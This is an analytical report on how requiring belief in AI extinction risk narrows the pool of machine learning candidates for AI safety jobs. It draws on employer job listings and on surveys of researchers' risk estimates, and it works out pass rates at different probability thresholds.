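# How much requiring belief in AI risk shrinks the machine learning hiring pool

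## What employers ask for and what has to be estimated

AI safety is research and policy work aimed at preventing advanced AI from causing serious harm, including human extinction. Some employers in the field want recruits who already take that risk seriously. Many people with the technical skills for these jobs come from machine learning, the branch of computer science behind today's AI, and they disagree widely about how dangerous AI is. An employer that hires only people who take the risk seriously therefore excludes some capable candidates.

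Suppose a safety team has 100 candidates who can all do the work, and its manager will take only those who believe that AI could be catastrophic. Perhaps nearly all of them would qualify if the manager means only that the idea is not silly, but perhaps only a handful would if the manager means that catastrophe is likely, or that no other problem with AI matters as much. Nobody can count how many qualify until the manager has said what a candidate must believe and how firmly, and without knowing where the 100 came from.

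A belief requirement is any hiring condition that a candidate hold some view about the danger of advanced AI, with or without a number attached. When such a view is given a number, it is usually a risk probability, which is a person's own estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Researchers often call it "p(doom)". There is no record of past AI catastrophes to check these estimates against, so two well-informed people can answer 1% and 50% without either having made an arithmetic error.

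### Why employers want believers

In 2026 BlueDot, an organisation that runs free courses on AI safety, spoke with more than ten hiring managers at safety organisations. The managers were short of people who could lead work on their own and who cared deeply about AI risk. They would accept people with little experience in the field, but they wanted candidates who could explain in their own terms why the work matters, and preferably candidates whose career choices supported that explanation. These organisations have fewer than 50 staff and cannot match the salaries of large technology companies, which is part of why they look for people with some motive besides pay. BlueDot has an interest in this account because it recommends its own 30-hour course as a signal of motivation, but employers with no course to promote want much the same thing.

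Advertised salaries only partly support the argument about pay. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research institute, offers $120,000 to $190,000 a year in its job advertisement *Research Scientist*. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offers $315,000 to $340,000 in *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, and OpenAI offers $295,000 to $445,000 in *Researcher, Misalignment Research*, both before equity. A researcher who chooses FAR.AI over either company gives up at least $100,000 a year. But METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, promises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs" in *Careers*, and METR (2026) listed an infrastructure post at roughly $286,000 to $429,000. Low pay can therefore explain a preference for believers at the smaller nonprofits, but not any such preference at the employers that pay the most.

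At those employers, the worry is instead that high pay may attract people who want only the pay. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Every candidate there goes through a culture interview, and one applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. This question tests motive rather than belief, so a candidate who puts the risk of catastrophe at 40% could fail it and one who puts it at 1% could pass. Surveys of belief therefore can't be used to estimate how many candidates would fail. The interview may not be a reliable measure either, since candidates can easily rehearse a conviction and some, Axios reports, pay thousands of dollars for coaching.

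Shared belief also reduces argument within a team. The AGI Safety and Alignment Team at Google DeepMind studies the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most of what people can do. In its 2026 hiring post, the team lists mission alignment first among the qualities it wants, before agency and teamwork, because its members get a lot done by being "on the same page". This reason has some force because much of the team's research concerns systems more capable than any that exist, and the case for a given project often rests on conceptual arguments about how such systems will behave. A researcher unconvinced by those arguments would presumably have trouble choosing between projects, let alone caring about them. Anthropic gives a similar reason on its careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, saying that a common mission lets staff act quickly instead of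 pulling towards competing goals.

### Concern, probability and priority

Belief requirements differ in kind as well as in strength. The weakest is a concern requirement, which a candidate meets by taking catastrophic AI risk seriously and thinking it worth researching. Someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 2% can easily meet it, because a chance that high would justify a good deal of research.

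A probability requirement excludes candidates who put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe below a threshold set by the employer. If the threshold is 10%, a candidate who estimates 2% does not qualify, even if their concern is sincere.

Under a priority requirement, candidates must consider extinction or loss of control over AI their biggest worry about the technology. This is usually the strictest condition, because a person may think catastrophe quite likely and still worry more about, say, a government using AI to stay in power permanently. But someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at only 3% might rank extinction first because it is irreversible, and so meet a priority requirement while failing a 10% threshold.

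### The wording employers use

Most of the criteria that employers in the field publish amount to a concern requirement, and some are very mild. Anthropic's Fellows Program offers four months of paid research under a mentor, and for the May and July 2026 cohorts the company looked for people "motivated by reducing catastrophic risks from advanced AI systems". For the January 2027 cohort, the careers office at USC Viterbi (2026), the University of Southern California's engineering school, described the condition as an interest in the company's mission of reducing potentially catastrophic consequences, alongside strong Python programming. Interest is a weaker condition than motivation, though the wording may be the school's own. The difference matters for permanent hiring because more than 40% of fellows in earlier cohorts received a full-time offer. Redwood Research, a safety research organisation,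 wants "a deep interest in AI safety and mitigating potential risks". Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, lists "mission-driven" as one of its five company values in *Careers at Apollo* and explains it as giving priority to work that reduces risks from advanced AI.

Anthropic sets an even milder condition for its Alignment Science team, which studies how to keep powerful future systems under control. It wants people who "care about the impacts of AI" and have some familiarity with technical safety research. A researcher who dismisses talk of extinction as nonsense but worries about biased hiring software could honestly claim to care about the impacts of AI.

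Some jobs have no stated belief requirement. FAR.AI lists research experience, an ability to communicate, and new ideas in alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. METR requires eight years of work with cloud systems for its infrastructure engineer and lists familiarity with "the wacky world of AI safety" as a nice-to-have. It is risky to assume that an employer has one requirement for every role, since a team may want belief in AI risk from the people who choose its research questions but only competence from those who maintain its servers.

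Other requirements for concern about AI risk are much more demanding. People on the team at Google DeepMind are "bought into" three propositions: that AGI might come soon, that it creates unprecedented and potentially existential risks, and that they have a responsibility to do something about it. The team says this is hard to judge from CVs alone, so it encourages candidates to write a paragraph on why they want the job, which a person reads. It presses those with no record of work on extreme risks to explain the change of direction. A short screening interview follows. OpenAI wants a misalignment researcher who is already thinking about these problems "night and day" and shares its mission. This requires sustained attention to the problems as well as belief in the risk, so it could exclude a very worried researcher who has spent her career on something else.

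ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for an international ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), has the clearest priority requirements. Its *Exceptional Talent, United States* seeks people who agree that prohibiting superintelligence is "the most important challenge of our times", although ControlAI says it has no hard requirements. Its *(Senior) Policy Advisor* (2026) is a little looser, asking that the candidate believe preventing extinction from superintelligence is among the most important uses of their time. Both are advocacy jobs, and ControlAI says it is not looking for technical experience in the advisor, so neither is very relevant to the supply of machine learning researchers.

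The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, turned from technical research towards policy in 2023. Its job listing *Technical Governance Researcher* asks for people who broadly share its values and are willing to work towards its goals, the main one being that the world should build an "Off Switch" for AI. A researcher who put the risk from AI at 30% but thought such a switch unworkable would struggle to meet that condition, though she would still be classed as a believer based on a survey question about risk.

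None of these nine employers publishes a minimum probability, such as 5% or 10%, that candidates must assign to the risk. Individual interviewers may well have one in mind, but as far as the public record shows, the threshold comes from analysts, who use it to turn "takes the risk seriously" into something a survey can count. Employers also do not treat their published conditions as strict. Anthropic and ControlAI both encourage people to apply even if they do not meet every qualification. A calculation that assumes a hard cut-off will therefore overstate the number of candidates such employers turn away.

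### The complaint about demanding alignment

Belief is only one of the things that narrow the applicant pool, and for technical posts it is probably not the main one. In the last quarter of 2025, MATS Research, which runs a fellowship for people entering the field, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They were so selective because there were too few senior people to supervise juniors. They wanted recruits who could work with little guidance and who had "research taste", the ability to pick promising questions. They trusted direct experience of a candidate, or a strong recommendation from a colleague they knew, over credentials, interviews and publications. They mentioned mission alignment mostly as something that could help an outsider be considered for a research role at a leading AI company.

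Employers are more divided about non-technical jobs. A separate set of eight interviews (one of them a written reply) covered people who run operations, finance and hiring, mostly at organisations that work on governance or field-building. Some put alignment with the mission first, because a new colleague can pick up background knowledge but a lack of commitment is hard to fix. Others put professional competence first. They argued that anyone who applies at these salaries has already shown some commitment, and that heavy screening for more of it crowds out strong candidates. The interviewers also suspected that managers confuse caring about the problem with knowing the field's debates and vocabulary. A manager could then mistake a committed newcomer who lacks the vocabulary for someone indifferent, or believe a fluent applicant who is only pretending to care. Eight interviews are too few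 to show how common either mistake is.

One reader of those findings was harsher, writing that the field should ask whether it attracts top talent at all. The reader's reasons for doubt included the demand for full mission alignment, careers that depend on discretionary donations, and the risk to one's reputation. People deterred in this way never apply, so they would not appear in any employer's count of rejections.

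Defenders of the requirement reply that hiring without it creates bigger problems. A former head of a small regional safety organisation argued that if you hire someone without a reasonable degree of value alignment, you must severely limit how far they can rise, which might work for an accountant but for few others. Defenders also reply that the requirement is less demanding than it sounds. Google DeepMind reports significant disagreement within its team about the details and the best plan, and BlueDot thinks the biggest barrier for capable newcomers is a lack of context, which a short course can supply. Both replies are reasonable, but neither includes a figure for how many able people the requirement puts off. When the critic pressed the interviewers, they conceded that they lacked the data to settle the question.

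### What the field's leaders believe

Employers publish no thresholds, so the next best guide is what people in charge of safety work believe themselves. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in work on threats to humanity's survival, asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Fifty-nine attendees let the organisers publish their answers, which had a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50% and the full range was 5% to 95%, with nine people giving 70% or more.

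The median answer, 25%, is a natural high threshold for an employer who wants recruits at least as worried as the typical leader. The lowest answer suggests a low threshold of 5%, which all 59 would meet.

These figures come from a summit on existential risk, where most attendees had already decided that the risk was worth devoting their careers to. One critic guessed that the circles invited account for only about 30% of thinking on the subject, and some attendees don't hire anyone. The question also covered risks other than AI. One respondent put most of their probability on indirect routes such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation, so 25% probably overstates what the group thinks about AI alone. "Disempowerment" also makes up much of the estimate. Another respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance that humanity permanently loses control.

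In the same group, the probability a person gave was a poor predictor of their priorities. When the organisers asked where the field should direct more or less of its resources, 43 of the 59 wanted more for the danger of people using AI to seize power, while the average answer on AI itself taking over leaned slightly towards less. The question was about changes to current spending, so a respondent could rank AI takeover first and still think it well enough funded. Even so, an employer would be guessing if they assumed that every leader at 25% or above would rank loss of control first.

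### The pass rate

The hiring pool for a job is the set of people who have the skill for it and would consider taking it. Let N be the number of people in the pool, B the risk probability of a person drawn from it, and t the employer's threshold. The pass rate is then

P(B ≥ t | qualified),

that is, the share of qualified people whose risk probability is at or above the threshold. The number who remain is

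N × P(B ≥ t | qualified).

If 40% of qualified researchers are at or above the threshold, a manager who starts with 100 qualified researchers drawn at random would keep 40 on average, and usually between 30 and 50. The formula is the same for a concern or priority requirement, with "meets the condition" in place of B ≥ t.

Drawn against the threshold, the pass rate makes a curve that can only fall or stay level as the threshold rises, because everyone who clears 25% has also cleared 10%. The summit's published figures are enough to sketch the curve for the field's leaders:

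| Threshold | Leaders who pass | Left from 100 such people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | all | 100 |
| 14% | about 75% | about 75 |
| 25% | about 50% | about 50 |
| 50% | about 25% | about 25 |
| 70% | 15% | 15 |

Answers bunch at round numbers, so the middle rows may be a few points too low. An employer who required an estimate of at least 25% would turn away roughly half of the people who lead the field. Among machine learning researchers in general, a smaller share would probably meet each threshold. The main source for that group is the AI Impacts surveys, which asked researchers who had published at leading machine learning venues.

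Estimating how many researchers would pass a belief threshold requires the distribution of their answers, not just the average. For example, two groups of 100 researchers could each have a mean risk probability of 10%, with everyone in the first answering 10%, while in the second 20 people answer 50% and 80 answer zero. A 10% threshold would keep all of the first group and 20 people from the second. A 25% threshold would keep the same 20 people and nobody from the first group.

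When an employer wants several beliefs at once, as Google DeepMind does, the share of people who hold all of them cannot be higher than the share who hold the rarest one. Among the summit's respondents, 73% gave at least a 50% chance that AI would be able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy by 2035. If a manager required both that view and a risk probability of 25%, between about 23 and 50 of every 100 leaders would remain. The figure would be about 37 if the two beliefs were unrelated, but it is probably a little higher, because expecting such AI sooner was weakly correlated with giving higher risks.

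An employer has to decide who counts as qualified before it can estimate how much a belief requirement shrinks the pool. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 machine learning researchers could do a job after some reading, and that 400 of them meet the belief requirement. Suppose also that 100 of the 1,000 already know the alignment literature, and that 90 of those 100 meet the requirement. If the employer counts all 1,000 as qualified, the requirement removes 60% of the pool and leaves 400 people. If it counts only the 100, the requirement removes 10% and leaves 90 people. Most of the loss in the second case comes from a smaller N, the number counted as qualified, and is easy to miss because it doesn't appear in the pass rate. A condition such as FAR.AI's, which asks for new ideas in alignment, can have this effect because people seldom have ideas about a problem they think is imaginary.

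About half of the technical staff at Anthropic had no machine learning experience before they joined, so a survey of published machine learning researchers covers only part of that company's hiring pool. The managers who spoke to MATS Research, by contrast, were looking for senior people who could set their own direction. That group is much smaller, and its views may differ from those of the average conference paper author.

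Willingness to take the job, the other half of the definition, also affects how many candidates the requirement excludes. If the manager's 100 candidates applied to a team known for its worries about AI, many doubters have already chosen not to apply, so the requirement will exclude fewer candidates than if a recruiter had picked 100 people from a conference programme.

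## Surveys that ask researchers for a probability of extinction

Katja Grace, lead researcher at the Berkeley research group AI Impacts, ran surveys in 2016, 2022 and 2023 among people with recent papers at leading machine learning venues. Of the available surveys, these come closest to sampling the people a recruiter would find by picking names from a conference programme. Respondents entered their own probabilities, so their answers can be used to plot a pass-rate curve, which shows the share of researchers who would meet a hiring requirement set at each probability.

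### Who answered, and when

For AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), Grace's team contacted about 4,271 people who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine learning conferences. Between June and August 2022, 738 of them answered at least some of the questions, a response rate of 17%. For AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the team found email addresses for 20,066 authors at six venues, offered $50 for taking part, and received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. The researchers who didn't respond may hold different views from those who did.

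*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a survey conducted in October 2023, less than a year after the launch of ChatGPT. It appeared as a preprint in January 2024 (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) and as a journal article in October 2025 (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025), so the later date can make the answers seem newer than they are. Grace ran a fourth survey in 2024, but AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which she wrote after the journal article came out, still describes the results as "coming soon". The newest published answers in the series are therefore three years old.

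### Four versions of the question

Nearly every respondent answered a broad question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that can, without help, "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents had to assume that HLMI "will at some point exist" and say how positive or negative they expected "the overall impact of this to be on humanity, in the long run". They divided 100% among five categories. The best was "extremely good", with fast-growing human flourishing as its example, and the worst was "extremely bad", with human extinction as its example.

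Grace later thought "extremely bad" ambiguous, since a respondent might have had in mind something well short of extinction. In 2022 she therefore added more direct questions. Each begins "What probability do you put on" and ends with the same outcome, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They differ in what comes between, or in a deadline:

- The general question names "future AI advances" as the cause.
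- The loss-of-control question names "human inability to control future advanced AI systems".
- The hundred-year question, new in 2023, repeats the general one and adds "within the next 100 years".

Each respondent saw only one of the three, chosen at random. The general question is almost word for word the definition of a risk probability, so it is the best match for a probability requirement. Grace and colleagues report these results for 2023:

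| Question | Respondents | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome question, "extremely bad" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| General question | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Loss-of-control question | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Hundred-year question | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

At a threshold of 10%, an employer would keep between 38 and 51 of every 100 researchers, depending on which question it used. Sampling error is small by comparison, about three percentage points either way for the general question.

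The mean answer to the outcome question, 9% for an extremely bad outcome, is oddly low. Extinction is the survey's own example of such an outcome, and the question assumes that HLMI will arrive, which ought to push the answer up. Yet a random half of the same people gave a mean of 16.2% when asked directly about extinction or disempowerment. Someone could defend both answers, for instance by holding that AI much weaker than HLMI could wipe out humanity, but few respondents can have had that in mind. The format is a likelier cause. Respondents dividing 100% among five categories have to take probability away from the good and neutral outcomes before giving any to the worst one, but they can write 20% in a single box without thinking about the other 80%.

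Answers to the outcome question also changed more between surveys. The share giving at least 10% to an extremely bad outcome fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023, a drop far too large to be sampling error, while the mean answer to the general question barely changed, from 15.7% to 16.2%. Adding four venues does not explain the drop, because Grace and colleagues found that authors from the two original conferences held much the same opinions as the rest. AI Impacts also changed the order of the questions in 2023, which may have contributed. The 2022 figure looks like the unusual one, since the mean for an extremely bad outcome was 9% in 2016, 14% in 2022 and 9% again in 2023.

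### The pass-rate curve

The published results give the share of respondents above only a few probability thresholds. For 2022, AI Impacts reported that 25% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome no chance, at least half gave it a 5% chance or more, and 48% gave it 10% or more. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) adds that 9% gave it at least 50%, up from 3% in 2016. For 2023, Grace and colleagues report that 57.8% gave it at least 5%, 37.8% gave it at least 10%, and one in ten gave it at least 25%.

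For the general question, the only published share is the 47% who gave at least 10%, so the rest of the distribution has to be calculated. The preprint reports a median of 5% and a gap of 19 points between the 25th and 75th percentiles. The 25th percentile must lie between 0% and 5%, so the 75th lies between 19% and 24%. People prefer round numbers, so the two values are probably 1% and 20%. About three quarters of respondents therefore gave 1% or more, at least a quarter gave about 20% or more, and no more than a quarter can have given 25% or more.

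A hypothetical set of round-number answers can match all the published statistics for this question: the median, the two quartiles, the mean of 16.2%, the standard deviation of 23 points and the 47% figure. In one such set, 60% of people answer at least 5%, 23% at least 25%, and 13% at least 50%. Other sets would also fit, so these three shares could each be off by several points.

| Threshold | "Extremely bad" outcome, 2022 | "Extremely bad" outcome, 2023 | General question, 2023 |
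| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | at most 75% (calculated) | no figure | about 75% (calculated) |
| 5% | at least 50% (published) | 58% (published) | about 60% (calculated) |
| 10% | 48% (published) | 38% (published) | 47% (published) |
| 25% | between 9% and 48% (calculated) | 10% (published) | about 23% (calculated) |
| 50% | 9% (published) | at most 10% (calculated) | about 13% (calculated) |

On the general question, an employer who raises the threshold from 1% to 10% loses about 28 of every 100 researchers. Raising it to 25%, the median answer among the leaders of the field, excludes about 24 more. Few researchers remain at that point, so doubling the threshold to 50% removes only about ten more.

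The choice of question matters more as the threshold rises. At 5%, the two 2023 columns nearly agree. At 25%, more than twice as many people meet the threshold on the general question as on the outcome question, and even more meet it on the loss-of-control question. The loss-of-control question has a median answer of 10% and an interquartile range of 29 points, so at least a quarter of the people who saw it answered 29% or higher.

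Other surveys suggest that the curve could be lower. Grace and colleagues cite a 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, in which 524 authors from the same two conferences gave an extremely bad outcome a median probability of 2%. Fewer than half would have passed a 5% threshold. The lower median might reflect the year, the slightly different wording, or both. Grace and colleagues also cite a 2022 forecasting study by Ezra Karger and colleagues, in which AI experts gave a median probability of 3% that AI drives humanity extinct by 2100. That question left out disempowerment and set a deadline, both of which should lower the answer, and the group was small enough that the true median could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 10%.

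### Why the curve falls in steps

Respondents give round numbers such as 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 50%, and hardly anyone answers 7%. As the probability required for hiring rises, the share of researchers who meet it therefore drops sharply at those numbers and stays nearly flat between them.

On the 2023 outcome question, 57.8% of respondents gave a probability of at least 5% and 37.8% gave at least 10%, so 20% answered somewhere from 5% up to just under 10%. Presumably almost all of that 20% wrote 5%. An employer who requires "at least 5%" would then keep 58 of every 100 researchers, while one who requires "more than 5%" would keep not many more than 38. Raising the threshold from 6% to 10% would exclude almost nobody.

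The same thing happens at 10%, a threshold that Grace and colleagues describe inconsistently. In the text of their journal article, they write that between 41% and 51% of respondents estimated a "greater than 10%" chance of extinction or disempowerment, but they write "at least" 10% in the abstract and "10% or higher" in the caption to the relevant chart. The published shares must include everyone who answered 10%, because the median answer to the loss-of-control question is exactly 10%. If 51% of people had answered that question with a number above 10%, the median would be above 10% too.

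The published results don't include the number of people who answered exactly 10%. On the general question, 47% gave 10% or more and at least a quarter gave about 20% or more, so the share above 10% could be anywhere from a quarter to 47%. In the set of answers described above, it is 33%. With that share, changing the requirement from "at least 10%" to "more than 10%" would exclude 14 of every 100 candidates, all of whom answered exactly 10%.

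The interquartile range for the hundred-year question is 19.9 percentage points, which most likely means a lower quartile of 0.1% and an upper quartile of 20%. Some researchers evidently answered with a fraction of a percent, and an employer with a threshold of 1% would reject them along with those who answered zero.

### Why neither the mean nor the median is a pass rate

Most accounts of the 2023 survey quote the median of 5%, the mean of 16.2%, or both. The median is the estimate of the researcher in the middle of the range of opinion. AI Impacts warns against reading it as the share of researchers who expect catastrophe, as people sometimes do. Nearly half of respondents gave 10% or more. About half of the group would meet a threshold of 5%, so the median marks one point on the pass-rate curve, but it doesn't show how quickly the curve falls at higher thresholds.

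The mean is much higher than the median because answers cannot go below 0% but can go up to 100%. If the quartiles are 1% and 20%, the least worried quarter of respondents answered at most 1%, the next quarter at most 5%, and the next at most 20%. These three quarters add at most (1 + 5 + 20) ÷ 4 = 6.5 points to the mean. The remaining 9.7 points or more, which is most of the 16% mean, must come from the most worried quarter, whose average answer was therefore at least 39%.

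The mean equals the area under the pass-rate curve, but curves with very different shapes can have the same area under them. An employer who set the threshold at 16%, thinking this required only ordinary concern, would turn away more than half of researchers, and probably about 70%.

### The puzzle of the loss-of-control question

In 2022, the median probability given for human extinction from an inability to control advanced AI was 10%, twice the 5% median on the general question about extinction from advances in AI. Nobody can consistently give the first a higher probability, because the general question includes loss of control along with other cases, such as a person deliberately using an obedient AI to kill everyone.

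Grace (2022) called the result weird in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, which reported the first results, and suggested that it might be an accident. Different people had answered the two questions, so no respondent had contradicted themselves, and the median was close to the divide between people who say 5% and people who say 10%. AI Impacts also offered the representativeness heuristic as an explanation. This is the habit of judging a specific story more likely than a general one because it better matches the picture in one's head. A respondent may find it easier to imagine machines getting out of hand than to imagine "AI advances" killing everyone.

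In 2022, only 149 people answered the general question and 162 answered the loss-of-control question, so it was quite possible that the medians were due to chance. In 2023, 1,321 and 661 people answered, and the medians were again 5% and 10%.

Grace was right that the medians exaggerate the difference. The share of respondents giving at least 10% was 47% for the general question and 51% for loss of control. Because these shares fall on either side of half, the medians are different round numbers, even though the shares differ by only about four percentage points. If the wording made no difference, a gap of that size would still occur by chance about one time in fifteen.

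The gap between the means is harder to attribute to chance. It was 4.8 points in 2022 and 3.2 points in 2023, in the same direction both times. Given the spread of answers that Grace and colleagues report, random assignment alone would produce a gap as large as the 2023 one less than 1% of the time. So naming loss of control probably raises people's answers, by about three points on average. The effect is concentrated among the more worried respondents, with the upper quartile of answers rising from about 20% to about 30%.

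The representativeness heuristic could explain this pattern, but so could a misreading. Respondents may have taken the question to mean "if humans were unable to control advanced AI, how likely would extinction be?", and the answer to that should be higher. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations. Adding a deadline, by contrast, lowered estimates, as it logically should. 41% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10% for the next hundred years, compared with 47% when there was no time limit.

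### Whether the questions are too vague to mean anything

Some researchers object to these surveys altogether. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, said he regretted taking part in the 2023 survey. He complained that it invited "baseless speculation about human extinction" without naming any mechanism, and that it left unclear what the imagined AI could do or when it would exist. He thought this vagueness was dangerous because it distracts from harms that are already happening. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to answer them. He thought they reflected the perspective of people who already expect doom, and that some required respondents to assume HLMI will be built, which not every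 researcher accepts. He also doubted that many respondents were doing a careful risk analysis.

Grace replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should find out, though not to the exclusion of other subjects. She has since argued, in AI Impacts' answers to critics, that even rough guesses are enough to disprove the old claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and that policy depends on guesses about the future whether or not anyone writes them down. She does not call the forecasts reliable, and the questionnaire asked only for people's "current best guesses".

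Dietterich's objection to assuming HLMI applies only to the outcome question. The three direct questions don't assume it, and respondents gave higher probabilities on those, so the assumption doesn't explain the worrying results. His objection to the framing has more support. The mean was 9% when respondents could also assign probability to good outcomes and extinction appeared only as an example, but between 14% and 19% when the questions mentioned only extinction and disempowerment.

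Van Erven wanted a mechanism and a date. Answers rose when the question specified loss of control, which is a small step towards a mechanism, and fell a little when it set a hundred-year limit. Neither change came close to eliminating the worry, but both questions are much less specific than he would like. "Loss of control" doesn't specify what the AI does next, and a hundred years is a long time. A question that described a full chain of events might get much lower answers, because each step can fail, or higher ones if the story is vivid.

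In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace concedes part of the point about vagueness, saying it is unclear how much of the probability people place on literal extinction and how much on disempowerment or other very bad outcomes. Some respondents wrote in dangers other than extinction, and she says researchers often seem more concerned about those. A researcher who answers 15% while thinking mainly of a permanent AI-backed dictatorship would pass an employer's 10% threshold, but might have little interest in research on AI systems that escape human control.

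People who write 5% may not mean anything close to 5%. Karger and colleagues found that college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI nearly a million times lower when they were first shown examples of improbable events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked to answer in the form "1 in X". If machine learning researchers reacted the same way, almost none would pass even a 1% threshold.

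Grace thinks this unlikely. Someone who puts the chance at one in a million but feels obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1, not 5. It would also be strange for 5% to mean "almost none" when so many other people gave 10%, 20% or 50% and presumably meant it. As far as she knows, only one study has found the effect, and respondents who had thought more about the subject gave somewhat higher numbers. These are good reasons to trust the curve at 5% and above, but not at 1%. Grace suspects that many of the people who entered 0% or 1% meant a tiny fraction of a percent, so the pass rate of about 75% at the 1% threshold is the least reliable figure on the curve.

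Dietterich's remark about careful analysis matters differently for hiring than for policy. The pass rate depends only on what researchers would say when asked, not on whether they are right about the danger. But someone who gave a probability in a few seconds, partway through a 16-minute questionnaire, might give a hiring manager a different one after a night's thought.

### Asking a candidate for a number

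An employer who asks "what's your p(doom)?" is asking an ambiguous question. One candidate may answer for literal extinction this century and another for any permanent loss of human power at any time, and the employer will compare the two numbers as if they measured the same thing. If the employer requires an answer of at least 10%, candidates who think of the question in terms of loss of control will pass slightly more often than equally worried candidates who think of AI in general. Those who first consider how well things could go will probably pass less often. Specifying the outcome, cause and time period in the question would at least treat candidates alike.

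Multiple-choice answers do not solve the problem. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted the general question for the audience of an event at Harvard, but offered ranges instead of an empty box. The median answer before the event was in the 40% to 60% range, which doesn't show whether a person who chose it would meet a threshold of 50%. The study better illustrates how much the source of candidates matters. At least half of that audience put the risk at 40% or more, compared with probably fewer than one in five of the researchers in the 2023 survey. The study explains the difference partly by the audience having chosen to come, though it also points to the changed wording and the two years of AI progress between the surveys.

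A round number is a poor threshold if the employer means to enforce it. Two candidates who say 5% and 10% may hold nearly the same view and differ only in which round number came to mind, yet a 10% threshold separates them. On the 2023 outcome question, about a fifth of all researchers answered 5% or just above it. The employer could ask for a range instead. An answer of "between 2% and 20%" is more informative than "5%", and it shows that a strict cut-off at 10% would be arbitrary.

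Survey respondents were anonymous and had nothing to gain from giving a particular answer. A candidate at a safety organisation knows which answer the interviewer hopes for, and can raise a sincere 3% to 15% with little risk because no one can check it. More people would therefore pass in an interview than the curve suggests, and the extra ones would be those most willing to exaggerate. Asking for the reasoning behind the number makes exaggeration harder. It also lets a researcher who says 3%, and can explain why 3% is alarming, show the concern most employers say they want.

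## Surveys that ask about worries, priorities and safety research

Employers in AI safety publish no minimum probability, and most ask for something looser, such as motivation to reduce catastrophic risks. Surveys about researchers' worries and priorities match that wording better than surveys that ask for a probability, but their results vary even more. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that 77% of AI experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, asked a much larger group to name the one thing that most worried them about AI, and 3% named existential risk, meaning extinction or some other irreversible catastrophe. An employer would expect a belief requirement to exclude fewer than one researcher in four based on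 the first figure, but nearly everyone based on the second.

Both figures can be right because the questions match different requirements. Agreeing that researchers should be concerned about a danger is enough to meet a requirement for mild concern, but only people who name that danger ahead of all others meet a requirement to treat it as the top priority. The AI Impacts surveys also included questions about safety research, and the answers fall in between.

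| What researchers said | Source | Share | Closest requirement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | Field | 77% | Concern, mild |
| Society should give safety research more priority | Grace and colleagues, 2023 survey | 70% | Concern, mild |
| Did not agree that catastrophic risks are overstated | Field | 57% | Concern, firmer |
| Alignment is a very important problem, or among the most important | Grace and colleagues, 2023 survey | 54% | Concern, firmer |
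| Greatest worry is existential risk, alignment or control | O'Donovan and colleagues | 4% to 7% | Priority |
| Greatest worry is existential risk | O'Donovan and colleagues | 3% | Priority, read narrowly |

### What the 77% agreed to

Field ran the survey during a fellowship at ERA, a Cambridge programme that includes AI safety researchers. Most of the 1,090 people who received it by email had written papers for NeurIPS. The rest included about 100 doctoral students, some LinkedIn contacts and safety researchers from the fellowship. The 111 who responded rated nine statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Field had drawn the statements from 42 interviews in which AI researchers explained what they thought of the case for existential risk.

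Because the sample is small, the 77% figure (78% in the paper's abstract) could be about eight points too high or too low. The safety researchers, about 9% of the sample, hardly affect it. Even if all of them agreed, the share among the other respondents would still be about 75%.

A bigger problem is that people can agree with the statement without committing to much. In the same survey, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are "generally overstated". The two shares add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents agreed with both statements. A person can consistently think that newspapers exaggerate a danger and still want engineers to work on it. But an employer might want people who think researchers should be concerned and who don't think the danger is overstated. Between 34% and 57% of Field's respondents would qualify. If the two answers were unrelated, the share would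 be 44%. It is probably somewhat higher, because people who think the risks are overstated are presumably less likely to want researchers to be concerned about them.

Some respondents also seem to have had other catastrophes in mind. Field defined AGI as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, and 42% of respondents agreed that it is "too far away to be worth worrying about". By the same arithmetic, at least 19% agreed with this and also thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Written comments suggest what such people might worry about instead. One respondent thought the most pressing risk was corporations using AI unethically, and another pointed to slow damage to society from fake news, inequality and autonomous weapons. Either could sincerely tell an interviewer that AI might be catastrophic, yet might be a poor fit for a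 team that studies how AI systems could escape human control.

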